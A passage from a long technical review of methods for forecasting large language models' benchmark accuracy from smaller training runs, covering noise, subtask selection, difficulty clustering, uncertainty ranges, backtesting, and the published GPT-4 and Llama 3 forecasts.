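Magnusson and colleagues ran the harder test of whether answer probabilities in small models predict the accuracy ranking of large ones. Decision accuracy rose from near chance to about 80% for HumanEval and MBPP. It stayed near chance for the two mathematics tests, including GSM8K, and exceeded 80% there only when the researchers also ranked the large models by answer probability.

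The advantage of answer probability also depends on how close the small models are to the target in compute. It was at least as good as accuracy at most small sizes, but accuracy tended to do better once the small runs used at least a tenth of the target's compute. Developers should therefore repeat the comparison as their models grow.

### Keeping the cleanest subtasks

MMLU's 57 subjects have different signal-to-noise ratios, so removing the noisiest ones can improve the overall ratio. Heineman and colleagues ranked the subjects by ratio and added them one at a time, from the highest down. The top 16 subjects alone had a higher ratio than the full test, and their decision accuracy was 2.6 percentage points higher. For AutoBencher, keeping six subtasks raised decision accuracy by 5 percentage points. Across 300 pairs of corpora, these gains amount to about 8 and 15 more correct decisions.

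Wrong answer keys may explain some of the low ratios. When the key is wrong, a better model can lose points by giving the right answer, which narrows the score gap between good and bad models. An earlier project had found 20 MMLU subjects in which at least 5% of the questions had errors, and ten of these were also among the 20 subjects with the lowest ratios. If errors and ratios were unrelated, the overlap would average about seven subjects and would reach ten or more about 8% of the time. The overlap suggests a link, but a low ratio alone does not show that a subject has a bad answer key.

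The main objection to this method is that it changes what the benchmark measures. An accurate forecast for 16 subjects is not a forecast of the published MMLU score, and the selection favors subjects that already separate small models. A subject in which every small model is still guessing has a low ratio, but it may be where a larger model improves. Removing it makes the score easier to use but leaves out part of what the forecaster wants to know.

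The reported gains may also be too large. In any set of models, some subjects will have high ratios by luck, and a forecaster who tests the selection on the same models will count that luck as an improvement. Heineman and colleagues report comparisons with randomly ordered subjects but no test on models that weren't used in the selection. With the DataDecide models, a developer could choose the subjects using 15 corpora and measure decision accuracy on the other ten.

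### Why more questions may not help

Adding questions reduces checkpoint noise only to the extent that the model's answers to them change independently. If each question's score has variance σ² across checkpoints and the correlation between any two questions is ρ, the variance of the average over n questions is:

$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+(n-1)\rho\right]$$

As n grows, the variance approaches ρσ² instead of zero. Even with a correlation of 0.001, going from 1,000 to 10,000 questions would lower the standard deviation by only about 26%, compared with 68% if the answers were independent.

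Heineman and colleagues tested the effect of benchmark size by drawing random subsets from six benchmarks. All six improved up to about 1,000 questions, but some gained little beyond that. A subset of 1,000 ARC-Easy questions had higher decision accuracy than all of MMLU, which has 14 times as many questions. A subset of 300 had less checkpoint noise than all of AutoBencher.

ARC-Easy works well for forecasting partly because its scores vary widely between corpora. Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't increase that spread, so writing questions that separate models better may help more than enlarging the test. Shrinking an existing benchmark, however, still adds uncertainty about the full score.

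### Averages over several tasks

Averaging over several tasks reduces noise if the tasks are similarly noisy, but including one very noisy task can increase it. Suppose nine tasks each have independent checkpoint noise of 0.3 points and a tenth has 3 points. The average of the nine has noise of 0.10 points, and adding the tenth raises it to 0.31.

This happened in Heineman and colleagues' measurements, where the average over 19 knowledge tasks had a signal-to-noise ratio of 9.8 for the 13B OLMo 2 model but only 1.6 for the 7B. The average was about ten times as noisy for the 7B. The stray checkpoint that probably inflated that model's noise on MMLU is a likely cause here too.

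A single task can also be more useful than an average that includes it. HellaSwag had a higher ratio than the average of nine common multiple-choice tasks at all four sizes of OLMo 2, from 1.5B to 32B. Its scaling-law error was also lower, at 0.3 points compared with 2.5 for the average. But HellaSwag doesn't test mathematics, so the choice of task still depends on what the forecaster wants to predict.

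Averages are most useful for forecasting a broad ability that no single task represents well. But Gadre and colleagues' results showed that an accurate forecast of the average doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts for the individual tasks.

### Grouping questions by difficulty

Forecasting only the predictable questions raises the same objection as dropping subjects, unless the forecaster can convert the result into a score for the whole benchmark. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese technology company ByteDance developed a way to do this, called Clustering-On-Difficulty, in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*.

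The method has four steps:

1. Have several small models answer each question 100 times, and record how often each model is right. Group questions whose success rates rise with model size in a similar way. Leave out questions that no small model ever solves.
2. Fit a separate curve of accuracy against compute to each group.
3. Keep only the groups with a clear upward trend, and extrapolate their curves to the target.
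4. Convert the average forecast for these groups into a score for the whole benchmark, using a smooth curve that relates the two scores in existing models.

The curve for each group is:

$$y(C) = g + (1-g)e^{-aC^{-b}-c}$$

C is compute, g is the chance level, a and b set how accuracy rises, and c limits the score even with unlimited compute.

Grouping helps because the average of many different curves may not follow the same formula as each curve. If a model's losses on two questions are 0.1 and 3, its probabilities of giving the correct answers are 90% and 5%, which average 48%. Converting the average loss of 1.55 to a probability gives only 21%. For two questions with losses of 1.5 and 1.6, both calculations give 21%. A single curve is therefore more reliable when the questions are similarly difficult.

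Xu and colleagues used eight smaller models to forecast a 70-billion-parameter model's scores on eight benchmarks, including GSM8K, MBPP and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The table shows the absolute errors in percentage points.

| Method | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Loss first, then accuracy | 5.29 | 9.39 |
| One curve of accuracy against compute | 3.10 | 6.00 |
| Clustering, without an outside model | 2.65 | 4.98 |
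| Clustering, with an outside model | 1.55 | 2.68 |

The researchers adjusted the curve in step 4 using an outside model, Qwen2-72B. Its scores were close to the target's on several benchmarks: both models scored 88.6% on GSM8K, and on MMLU-Pro Qwen2-72B scored 56.9% and the target 57.3%. A developer building the strongest model yet would have no similar model to use. Without this adjustment, clustering improved on a single curve by less than half a point on average.

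Xu and colleagues also compared clustering methods, formulas and cut-offs on this same target. The error of 1.55 points is for the combination they chose, so it may be somewhat optimistic. It is also unclear whether the target's results influenced the grouping. They say these results were not used, but their appendix describes nine success rates per question, although there were only eight smaller models.

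A second test used a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only part of its network for each token. The researchers reused the groups from their earlier models, and the average error was 3.1 points, compared with 4.0 for a single curve. The largest error, 8.1 points on MBPP, was slightly worse than the single curve's largest.

The repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. To reduce noise further, the researchers sampled 100 answers from each of three neighboring checkpoints, which comes to 2,400 answers per question for eight models. Reusing the groups for later models would spread that compute across more models, but the weaker mixture-of-experts result suggests that the groups don't transfer perfectly.

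### Fine-tuning every model before the test

Models can also score differently because some have seen more material like the test during training. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) reduced this difference by fine-tuning every model on a benchmark's training questions before testing it. The study covered 61 models and 24 benchmarks.

Different benchmarks then ranked the models much more consistently. The average Kendall's τ between two benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so they put about 88% of model pairs in the same order, up from 76%. For models without instruction tuning, loss on general text before fine-tuning also predicted which would score better afterwards.

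That second result matters for forecasting because it suggests that uneven preparation for a test weakens the link between loss and score. But the study compares rankings of existing models with up to 14 billion parameters and does not forecast a larger model's accuracy. The method is also less useful for forecasting when the ladder and target models share a data mix, since they will have seen similar material. It is more relevant to comparing models trained on different mixes.

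Fine-tuning takes a lot of compute, with 1,464 fine-tuned models in all, each the best of runs at three learning rates. The resulting score measures how well a model could do after fine-tuning on the task, which may differ considerably from how the released model performs.

### How developers use these remedies

In *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on its next family of open models, the Allen Institute for AI says it now uses bits per byte for decisions with small models, generally those with less than 1 billion parameters. For later decisions, it switches to accuracy and other usual scores. It chose this division after scoring 25 ladder models and 70 models from other developers to see where each metric could still distinguish models.

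The developers used bits per byte to choose the training data. They trained many models with 30 million parameters, each on a different data mix, and fitted a formula for each task that predicts bits per byte from the mix. They then searched for the mix with the lowest predicted average across tasks, while limiting how often they would have to repeat any source. The largest Olmo 3 model has about 1,000 times as many parameters as these test models, but the method only has to identify a good mix, so it doesn't need to forecast the final score accurately.

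The developers also measured signal-to-noise ratios, using the last 50 checkpoints of the 13B OLMo 2 model for the noise and ten outside models for the signal. They made several changes as a result:

- They replaced 1,000-question samples with full test sets where these were available.
- They dropped BoolQ because models kept switching between favoring the more common answer and the less common one.
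- They kept CruxEval, a test of predicting what a program will do, but reported it separately because it made the programming average too noisy.
- They sampled more answers per problem on some programming tests.

They also use 23,000 scores to group benchmarks that rank models similarly, and average within each group. They move some tasks by hand so that all the tasks in a group share a format. The groups match the decisions the developers make, such as whether to add more code to the training data.

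The developers held out four tests and did not run them on Olmo 3 before its release, to guard against choosing benchmarks and data that happen to suit each other. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* had already recommended that developers state which tests they used during development and which they held out. Both the 7B and 32B Olmo 3 models beat their OLMo 2 predecessors on all four held-out tests. On MMLU-Pro, the 32B model scored 49.7%, compared with 46.9% for its predecessor. The gains therefore extended beyond the development tests, although MMLU-Pro is closely related to MMLU, which the developers did use. The comparison also can't separate the effect of better benchmarks from the effects of other changes, including the new training data.

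## Stating the forecast and its uncertainty

A forecast of "about 51% on MMLU" is hard to judge because it leaves open how large an error would count against it. A testable forecast needs a precisely defined score, a range and a probability. For example, a forecast could give the 13B OLMo 2 model, at the end of its first training stage, a 70% chance of scoring between 49.7% and 52.9% on MMLU in the answer-text format with five solved examples.

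A very wide range will contain almost any score, so a fair evaluation must also consider width. Statisticians often use the interval score, which is the width of the range plus a penalty if the actual score falls outside it. For an 80% range, the penalty is ten times the distance to the nearest end. If a model scores 53%, a range of 48% to 52% gets 4 + 10 = 14, and a range of 40% to 60% gets 20. Lower is better, so the narrower range does better here despite missing by one point.

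### What the range has to cover

In a two-step forecast, the prediction error is approximately:

$$\text{forecast} - \text{actual} \approx \frac{d\,\text{Acc}}{dL}\,\delta_L + \delta_2 - \varepsilon_T$$

Here δ_L is the error in the predicted loss, which the slope of the sigmoid converts into points of accuracy. δ₂ is the error that step 2 would make even with the right loss, and ε_T is the checkpoint noise in the target's score. Both δ_L and δ₂ can have a random part, from uncertainty in the fitted constants, and a systematic part, from a curve with the wrong shape.

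| Source of error | How to estimate it before the target exists |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint noise in the target | Late checkpoints of the largest ladder model |
| Uncertain constants | Refits to resampled runs, and other fits that match the ladder equally well |
| Step 1 error | Loss errors on held-out models, multiplied by the slope of step 2 |
| Systematic error | Accuracy errors on held-out models, and disagreement between different designs |

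A forecast range based on checkpoint noise alone leaves out most sources of error. On ARC-Challenge, two standard deviations of checkpoint noise in the ladder models would have given a range of 50.5% to 52.5% for the 7B model, which scored 61.9%.

### Uncertainty in the fitted constants

Forecasters usually estimate this uncertainty with the bootstrap. They draw runs at random from the ladder, with repeats allowed, refit the curve, and do this a few hundred times to see how much the forecast varies. With 16 runs, each draw contains only about ten different runs, which is not many for fitting a formula with five constants.

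The bootstrap also can't detect a wrong formula, because every refit uses the same one. In an extreme case from *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) fitted Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to small networks that classify handwritten digits, then predicted the loss of the runs with the most compute. The predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.4. Over 200 bootstrap refits, the typical error on a log scale stayed between 0.328 and 0.334 in 95% of cases, so resampling gave almost no hint of the problem. The formula was a poor choice for these networks, which saw the same data many times and could overfit. On Hoffmann and colleagues' own language models, the typical error was only about 2%.

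Even with the right formula, the ladder may not determine the constants. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) refitted four published ladders with the five-constant formula and the usual fitting method, which starts from many sets of constants and keeps the best result. They then searched for other constants that fitted the same ladder at least as well. At 300 times the compute of the largest run, the fits' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 on one ladder and 146 on another.

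Those factors overstate the problem for loss, which falls slowly as compute grows. A 300-fold gap is also wider than the 80-fold gap between Bhagia and colleagues' ladder and their 7B target. But the search may have missed some fits, so the true disagreement could be larger than the study found, but not smaller. The study also did not convert the losses into accuracy.

More starting points did not always produce a better fit; on the Llama 3 ladder, 32 did better than 3,125. Mlodozeniec and Frei therefore developed a method that divides the possible constants into regions and discards any region that cannot contain a near-best fit. For a formula with three constants, it can find each end of the forecast range in under a minute. For five constants, reaching the required precision took more compute than they had. A forecaster can still keep every fit that comes close to the best one and report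 the spread of their predictions. The method does not establish which of these fits is more likely to be right, so the spread has no probability attached.

### How fitting choices change the forecast

A forecaster makes many small decisions to produce a curve, and some matter more than others. In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) varied these decisions one at a time to see how each changed the recommended balance between model size and training data. They used their own models of 12 million to 1 billion parameters and two published sets of runs.

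The range of models included in the fit clearly affected the recommended number of tokens per parameter. Fitting only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter led to a recommendation of fewer than 18 for large models, while fitting only runs with at least 22 led to a recommendation of more than 22. Leaving out the paper's own models above about 100 million parameters also changed the recommendation considerably. Learning rates, starting values and the use of unfinished checkpoints all mattered, though not in a consistent direction. Excluding the embedding parameters, which represent the individual tokens, from the model's size mattered with one set of runs. Using 6ND instead of a more exact count of operations made no visible difference.

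These experiments concern loss and the best use of compute, so they don't give the effect on a benchmark forecast in points. Bhagia and colleagues made two forecasts for the same target, one with task loss and one with C4 loss, and their published errors bound the difference between the two in points.

| Task | Gap between the two 7B forecasts (points) | Error with task loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
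| PIQA | At most 1.4 | 0.8 |
| MMLU | At most 1.7 | 0.6 |
| HellaSwag | 2.5 to 4.8 | 1.2 |
| Social IQa | 2.5 to 4.9 | 1.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.2 to 7.3 | 3.1 |
| OpenBookQA | At least 4.2 | 5.2 |
| ARC-Easy | At least 6.9 | 8.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | At least 9.6 | 10.4 |

The designs gave very different forecasts for the three tasks with the largest errors. A developer could have seen this disagreement before training the 7B model, so it is a useful warning. Agreement is a less reliable sign of accuracy, since two designs can give similar forecasts that are both wrong.

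### Backtesting

The hold-out backtest that helps reveal a wrong curve can also set the width of the forecast range, because it measures all the sources of error together.

1. Set aside every run of the largest ladder size, including the unfinished checkpoints used in step 2.
2. Refit both steps to the remaining runs, with the same formulas, filters and starting values as in the real forecast.
3. Predict each hidden run. Record the error in the loss, the error of step 2 when given the actual loss, and the chained error, all with their signs.
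4. Repeat with other cut-offs.
5. Use the errors to set the width of the range, and never make it narrower than the checkpoint noise implies.

Krajewski and colleagues carried out the fourth step with their direct formula. Its errors stayed fairly low on most benchmarks at every cut-off they tried, which is more reassuring than a good result at only one cut-off.

The simplest form of conformal prediction gives a rule for the fifth step. If a forecaster has k past errors and the next error is equally likely to take any rank among them, it will be no larger than the largest past error with probability k/(k + 1). Four hidden runs therefore give an 80% range at best, and a 95% range requires 19. Bryant and Liu also use conformal prediction to put ranges on forecasts of loss.

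The guarantee doesn't hold for a ladder, though, because the target is much further from the fitted models than the hidden runs are. Bhagia and colleagues' largest ladder model is 1.7 times the size of the next one, and the 7B target is 5.4 times the size of that largest model. If errors grew in proportion to the logarithm of the ratio between the predicted model's size and the largest fitted model's, a forecaster would have to multiply the backtest errors by about 3.2. Under the same rule, errors would grow by 39% between the 7B and 13B targets. The average accuracy error actually grew by 9% and the error in C4 loss by 90%, so the rule is only a rough guide.

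With four model sizes, the ladder also allows just one good backtest by size, because hiding two sizes would leave too few to determine both an exponent and a floor. A fifth size would therefore improve the error estimate as well as the fit.

### Errors that persist from one target to the next

If a developer has already trained a medium-sized model, the errors in forecasting its accuracy are a much better guide to the errors to expect for a larger model. Across Bhagia and colleagues' eight tasks, the absolute errors for the 7B and 13B models have a correlation of 0.97, which falls to 0.89 without the two ARC tasks.

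The errors at 7B and 13B were also similar in size. A range of plus or minus the 7B error around the forecast would have contained the 13B model's score on only two of the eight tasks, but a range twice as wide would have contained it on all eight.

The errors also had the same direction, so a forecaster could have corrected for them. On ARC-Challenge, adding the 7B forecast's shortfall of 10.4 points to the 13B forecast of 52.7% gives 63.1%, and the 13B model scored 63.8%. Applying this correction to every task would have reduced the 13B model's average error from 4.2 points to 0.8.

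Some of this agreement comes from using the same curves for both forecasts. The two targets are also close in scale, and the correction would probably work less well over a larger gap. The error on ARC-Easy already grew from 8.0 to 10.0 points, an increase larger than its checkpoint noise can explain.

Training a 7B model just for a backtest takes about 31 times as much compute as the whole ladder. That is 41% of the compute for the 13B target, which would be hard to justify, but less than 2% for a target trained with 10²⁵ operations. Many developers release models in several sizes anyway, so they could run the backtest without any extra training. They could also add the medium-sized model to the fit, although they would then need to backtest the new curve.

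### Two worked ranges

These are the forecast ranges for the 13B model, based only on the ladder and the 7B results. MMLU is the low-noise task and OpenBookQA is the noisy one.

| | MMLU | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 51.3% | 44.9% |
| Checkpoint noise, from the ladder | 0.14 points | 1.1 points |
| 7B error due to step 1 | 0.8 points | 1.2 points |
| 7B error due to step 2 | 0.1 points | 4.1 points |
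| Both steps combined, as if independent | 0.8 points | 4.2 points |
| 7B chained error | 0.6 points | 5.2 points |
| Range, twice the larger of the last two | 49.7% to 52.9% | 34.5% to 55.3% |
| Range from noise alone | 51.0% to 51.6% | 42.6% to 47.2% |
| Actual score | 51.6% | 48.6% |

For MMLU, step 1's prediction of the 7B model's loss was off by about 0.01 bits per byte, which is equivalent to 0.8 points of accuracy given the slope of step 2. The combined error is the square root of the sum of the two steps' squared errors.

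Using the larger of the combined and chained errors avoids understating the uncertainty when the errors from the two steps happen to cancel. On Social IQa, errors of 4.0 and 2.8 points partly cancelled, leaving a chained error of only 1.2 points. They may not cancel next time, so the safer figure is the 4.9 points obtained by combining them as if they were independent. On OpenBookQA, both steps erred in the same direction, so the chained error is larger and safer to use. Neither calculation adds checkpoint noise separately, because the 7B model's score already included some.

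These ranges are weaker than the usual "two standard deviations" because each relies on a single past error. If the 7B and 13B errors were independent draws from the same normal distribution centred on zero, a range of twice the 7B error either side of the forecast would cover the 13B result only about 70% of the time. Reaching 95% would require 12.7 times the 7B error, which is 66 points either side for OpenBookQA. Doubling worked on all eight tasks because the errors in this study were far from independent, but that doesn't justify calling the result a 95% range.

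A range of 21 points for OpenBookQA is also too wide for most decisions. Correcting for the 7B error gives a forecast of 50.1%. If checkpoint noise in the two models' scores were the only remaining error, the range would be 46.5% to 53.7%, which contains the actual score. The same calculation for MMLU gives 51.5% to 52.3%, which also contains the actual score. The narrower range contains the actual score on six of the eight tasks but misses it on HellaSwag and ARC-Easy, so it needs some allowance for errors that change with scale.

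### Methods that produce ranges directly

Some newer methods predict a distribution of scores instead of a single number. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) assumes that a few underlying abilities explain a model's results across many benchmarks. When fitted to models from two public leaderboards, the framework gave 95% ranges that contained nearly all the actual scores. The ranges were narrow except on GPQA and MuSR, two difficult reasoning benchmarks where scores do not rise cleanly with model size.

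The width of the ranges came mainly from variation between models that the method could not explain, and much less from uncertainty in its constants. More data of the same kind would therefore do little to narrow them. The test is encouraging, but it covers models from many developers, and predicting the accuracy of one of these may be easier than extrapolating well beyond the largest model in a ladder.

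Other methods use a neural network trained in advance to continue curves. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* tested one called LC-PFN, which reads the first 20% of a run's scores and returns five quantiles for each later checkpoint. The 10% and 90% quantiles form an 80% range. Its central forecasts were less accurate than NeuNeu's, probably because it was not trained on benchmark scores. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) applies this type of network to scaling laws. A backtest is still worthwhile with any of these methods, since a stated 80% range may contain the actual score much less than 80% of the time.

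### Choosing what to forecast

If the backtest shows that an accuracy forecast is too uncertain to use, what to report instead depends on what can still be learned from the small models.

| What the ladder and backtest show | What to publish | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scores are well above chance and rising, backtest errors are small for the decision at hand, and different designs agree | Accuracy, with a range from the backtest | MMLU in the answer-text format |
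| Scores are rising, but backtest errors are large or designs disagree | Accuracy, with a wide range | ARC-Challenge |
| Accuracy is too noisy or too close to chance, but loss improves steadily | Task loss, with no claim about accuracy | Short programming problems |
| The developer only needs to choose between data mixes, and small models rank them reliably | A ranking | ARC-Challenge scores of 150M models |
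| Accuracy is at chance and loss shows no steady trend, or the target will use a different data mix or answer format | No forecast | MMLU in the answer-letter format, from the ladder alone |

Whether a forecast error is small depends on the decision. An error of 2 points is acceptable for a rough estimate of ability but too large for choosing between two designs whose scores differ by one point.

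A task with scores near zero may still be usable if the forecaster makes it easier. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) describes giving models hints at eleven levels of strength, so that small models have some successes to measure. The method fits a single formula relating scores to both compute and hint level, then uses it to predict how the largest models in a family will score without hints. It is meant for benchmarks on which some, but not all, of the small models score zero. It also assumes that the effect of hints changes with scale as the formula describes.

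### What a published forecast should disclose

Readers often can't check a scaling law because the paper leaves out how the researchers fitted it. Of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 28 described the curve fitting, 19 provided analysis code, and 17 provided scores or checkpoints. A benchmark forecast needs the same information and some details of its own:

- the target's parameters, training tokens, data mix and learning-rate schedule, and the checkpoint that counts
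- the benchmark version, questions, prompt, answer format and length correction
- the size, training length and scores of every ladder run, including any runs the forecaster left out and why
- the formulas, fitting method, starting values and filters, with enough decimal places in the constants to reproduce the forecast
- the forecast, its range, the probability attached to the range and the calculation behind it
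- the backtest errors, with signs, for every task tried, including those the forecaster dropped
- the forecasts from any other designs the forecaster considered
- the date of the forecast, and a public, time-stamped copy made before anyone evaluates the target

Registering a forecast in advance prevents the forecaster from choosing whichever design happened to suit the target. The model card for Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, part of a set of open models called Delphi, reports such a forecast. The developers registered a prediction for the final loss of their largest model, which has 25 billion parameters, using one three-hundredth of that model's training compute. The prediction was within 0.2% of the actual loss.

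Delphi is also one of the four ladders on which Mlodozeniec and Frei found widely different fits, so the forecast's accuracy may have depended partly on the developers' choice of method as well as on the data. That forecast was of loss. Marin also forecast performance on MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K, using a two-step method with a sigmoid fitted to models from outside the set, but the card reports no errors for those forecasts.

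## What these forecasts can say about frontier capabilities

Most of the evidence on noise and curve fitting comes from testing pretrained models with at most 32 billion parameters on fixed questions. Policy and safety decisions concern much larger systems that developers train further after pretraining and that can use software tools to work through long tasks. OpenAI and Meta have each published forecasts for a model at the frontier of its day, but these forecasts covered only a small part of what each model could do.

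### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

*GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two successful forecasts. The first was of GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's internal code, which was not in the training data. The researchers fitted a power law with a floor to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They made the prediction shortly after the run began, without using any of its results.

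The second forecast was of performance on HumanEval, the set of 164 programming problems, from models with at most one thousandth of the compute. The researchers did not predict the share of problems solved. They predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate, which is how often a model's attempts at a problem succeed:

$$-\mathbb{E}_P[\log(\text{pass rate}(C))] = \alpha C^{-k}$$

C is compute, P is the set of problems in the average, and α and k are fitted constants. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as a rise from 10% to 100%. So small models that almost always fail can still show progress if they make enough attempts to succeed occasionally.

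The logarithm also changes what is being forecast. Pass rates of 90% and 10% on two problems average 50%, but averaging their logarithms and converting back gives 30%. Accurately forecasting the average log pass rate is therefore not the same as forecasting GPT-4's headline HumanEval score, which was 67.0%.

OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. Equal groups would have about 25 problems each. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group, which is the one shown in the published plot, and almost as good for the other five, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. The method needs every model to solve every problem at least once, so it cannot forecast an ability that the small models lack completely. This is a serious limitation for safety, where the concern is often a new ability.

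The GPT-4 report also includes a task, Hindsight Neglect, on which accuracy had fallen as models grew but rose again with GPT-4. The model must judge whether a bet was worth taking, given its odds and payoffs. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, every solved example in the prompt is a good bet that won or a bad bet that lost. The test question then describes, for instance, a good bet that lost, so a model that has learned to judge bets by their outcome gets it wrong. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend would have predicted a further decline, even with more precise measurements of the small models.

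OpenAI registered its HumanEval predictions before training finished. It said it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before future large runs began, and hoped other developers would do the same. Marin later publicly registered a loss forecast for its 25-billion-parameter Delphi model, a much smaller system.

### Meta's forecast for Llama 3

Meta used a two-step method much like the ladder's to forecast the ARC-Challenge accuracy of its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the small models used between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² operations, and the target used 3.8 × 10²⁵. The paper calls this an extrapolation over four orders of magnitude, though the gap from the largest small run is a factor of 3,800, which is a little less. The forecast was only slightly too low, but the text doesn't give the error in percentage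 points.

This gap is much wider than the roughly 80-fold one over which Bhagia and colleagues missed ARC-Challenge by 10.4 points. But Meta extrapolated only the loss across the full factor of 3,800. To convert loss to accuracy, it fitted the sigmoid to its older Llama 2 models as well as the new small ones, and the largest Llama 2 had used about one fiftieth of the target's compute. Bhagia and colleagues had no such models, and almost half of their error came from the sigmoid.

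Using older models in the forecast was risky because Llama 2 had a different data mix and tokenizer, so the shared curve could have been wrong for Llama 3. The target was also close to the ceiling (the fine-tuned 405B model scored 96.9% on ARC-Challenge), where an S-shaped curve flattens and errors in the loss have less effect on the predicted accuracy. Meta showed the result for this benchmark only, so its success is weak evidence about other tasks.

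### The claim that progress is impossible to predict

A 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. Using tasks on which DeepMind had tested its Gopher models, the post compared each task's gain from a small model to the 7-billion-parameter version with its gain from there to the 280-billion-parameter version. The correlation between the two gains was about zero, both on BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks, and on the subjects of MMLU. For Google's PaLM models, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, the R² was 0.04.

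Commenters pointed out that many MMLU subjects have only about 100 questions and that the smaller models scored near chance. The author replied that noise should make the correlation between the two gains negative, because a lucky score for the middle model raises the first gain and lowers the second. If all three models' scores were equally noisy and nothing else differed between tasks, the correlation would be −0.5.

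That answer assumes that the second gain is also mostly noise. Suppose instead that the two smaller models are guessing, with 3 points of noise each, while the largest model's real gains have a standard deviation of 15 points across tasks. If its own noise is negligible, the expected correlation is:

$$r = \frac{-3^2}{\sqrt{(3^2+3^2)(15^2+3^2)}} \approx -0.14$$

With about 60 tasks, a correlation has a standard error of roughly 0.13, so this result would be hard to distinguish from zero. Small models near chance would therefore produce roughly what the post found for Gopher. When the author repeated the analysis on only the smaller Gopher models, the correlation turned negative, as expected if both gains are mostly noise.

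The explanation is less certain for PaLM. One reply argued that the PaLM gains were positively correlated when measured on a more suitable scale. Another suggested that tasks follow S-shaped curves that start to rise at different model sizes, so accuracy on a task could barely change over the first increase in model size and rise steeply over the second, or the reverse. Whatever the explanation, the post tests whether one past gain predicts the next. That is a much weaker method than fitting a curve to many models, so its failure does not show that curve fitting fails.

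### Post-training and undisclosed compute

A ladder forecast applies to a pretrained model, but the public uses a post-trained one. GPT-4's base model and the version trained with human feedback did equally well, on average, on multiple-choice exam questions.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training program rewards successful attempts, now has a much larger effect on some tasks. It has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. A developer can therefore raise a coding score considerably without changing the pretrained model's size or data, the two inputs to the ladder's formula.

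Late training can also affect small and large models differently. Meta tried finishing the pretraining of Llama 3 on a mix that included the training questions of two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MATH. The 8B model's results improved by 24.0% on GSM8K and 6.4% on MATH, but the 405B model's barely changed. Fitting a curve to small models trained this way would raise its low end and make the benefit of scale look too small.

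One remedy is to fit the curve to post-trained models. *Hinted Scaling Laws* does this for several model families, and its formula fits them closely. It tests only benchmarks where, without hints, some models in a family score zero and others score above zero, so it focuses on abilities that first appear partway through a family's range of models.

Developers also often don't publish the figures that outsiders need to fit a scaling law. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training compute and data. Without compute figures, people usually plot scores against release dates, so the trend combines the effects of larger models, better algorithms and more post-training. In December 2026, thezvi reported in *AI #197* that OpenAI had published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested it as a measure of progress. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, gives outsiders a measure of pretraining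 alone, but they still have to estimate abilities from it.

Developers keep some of their forecasts private. In 2026, Anthropic showed METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, internal data that included forecasts of future models' metrics, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of a METR report. Outsiders cannot check such forecasts against the results.

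### Forecasting across model families

With enough public models, a forecaster can avoid training a ladder at all. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) introduced a method that uses the published scores of roughly one hundred models from many developers. It assumes that a few underlying abilities account for most of the differences in their scores:

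$$\text{score}_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_j + b_j\cdot s_i)}} \qquad s_i = \theta_f \log C_i + \nu_f$$

Here sᵢ is a short list of model i's abilities, and aⱼ and bⱼ describe how benchmark j depends on them. The second equation converts the model's compute Cᵢ into abilities, using constants θ and ν that all models in family f share. One family may need ten times as much compute as another to reach the same abilities, but both follow the same curves from abilities to benchmark accuracy.

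The method estimates the abilities from benchmark scores using principal component analysis, which finds the few combinations of scores that vary most between models. The forecaster fits the curves to weaker models and uses them to predict the performance of stronger ones. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that these forecasts were more accurate than ones based on compute or parameter count. According to the review of earlier work in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, the original study also used the abilities to predict results on agent and reasoning tasks.

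For a closed frontier model, only the first equation is usable, because C is unknown. A forecaster can estimate a finished model's score on one benchmark from its scores on others, but has no direct way to predict the next model's score. The simple benchmarks also stop helping once models approach 100%, because they no longer separate good models from better ones.

Newer methods address some of these limits. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* accounts for systematic differences between model families and correlations between benchmarks, both of which it says earlier work on benchmark scaling ignored. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* reports that its trained network also worked on model families that were not in its training data. However, the network needs checkpoints from early in a model's training run, and outsiders rarely have these for frontier models.

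Averages are easier to predict than single tasks here too. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* fitted a sigmoid to smaller models' overall results on benchmarks such as MMLU and forecast the scores of models with up to ten times as much compute. The forecasts missed by 6 points on average, and the errors grew with the gap in compute. The method also needed some models that had already begun to improve.

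### When the scoring rule matters more than noise

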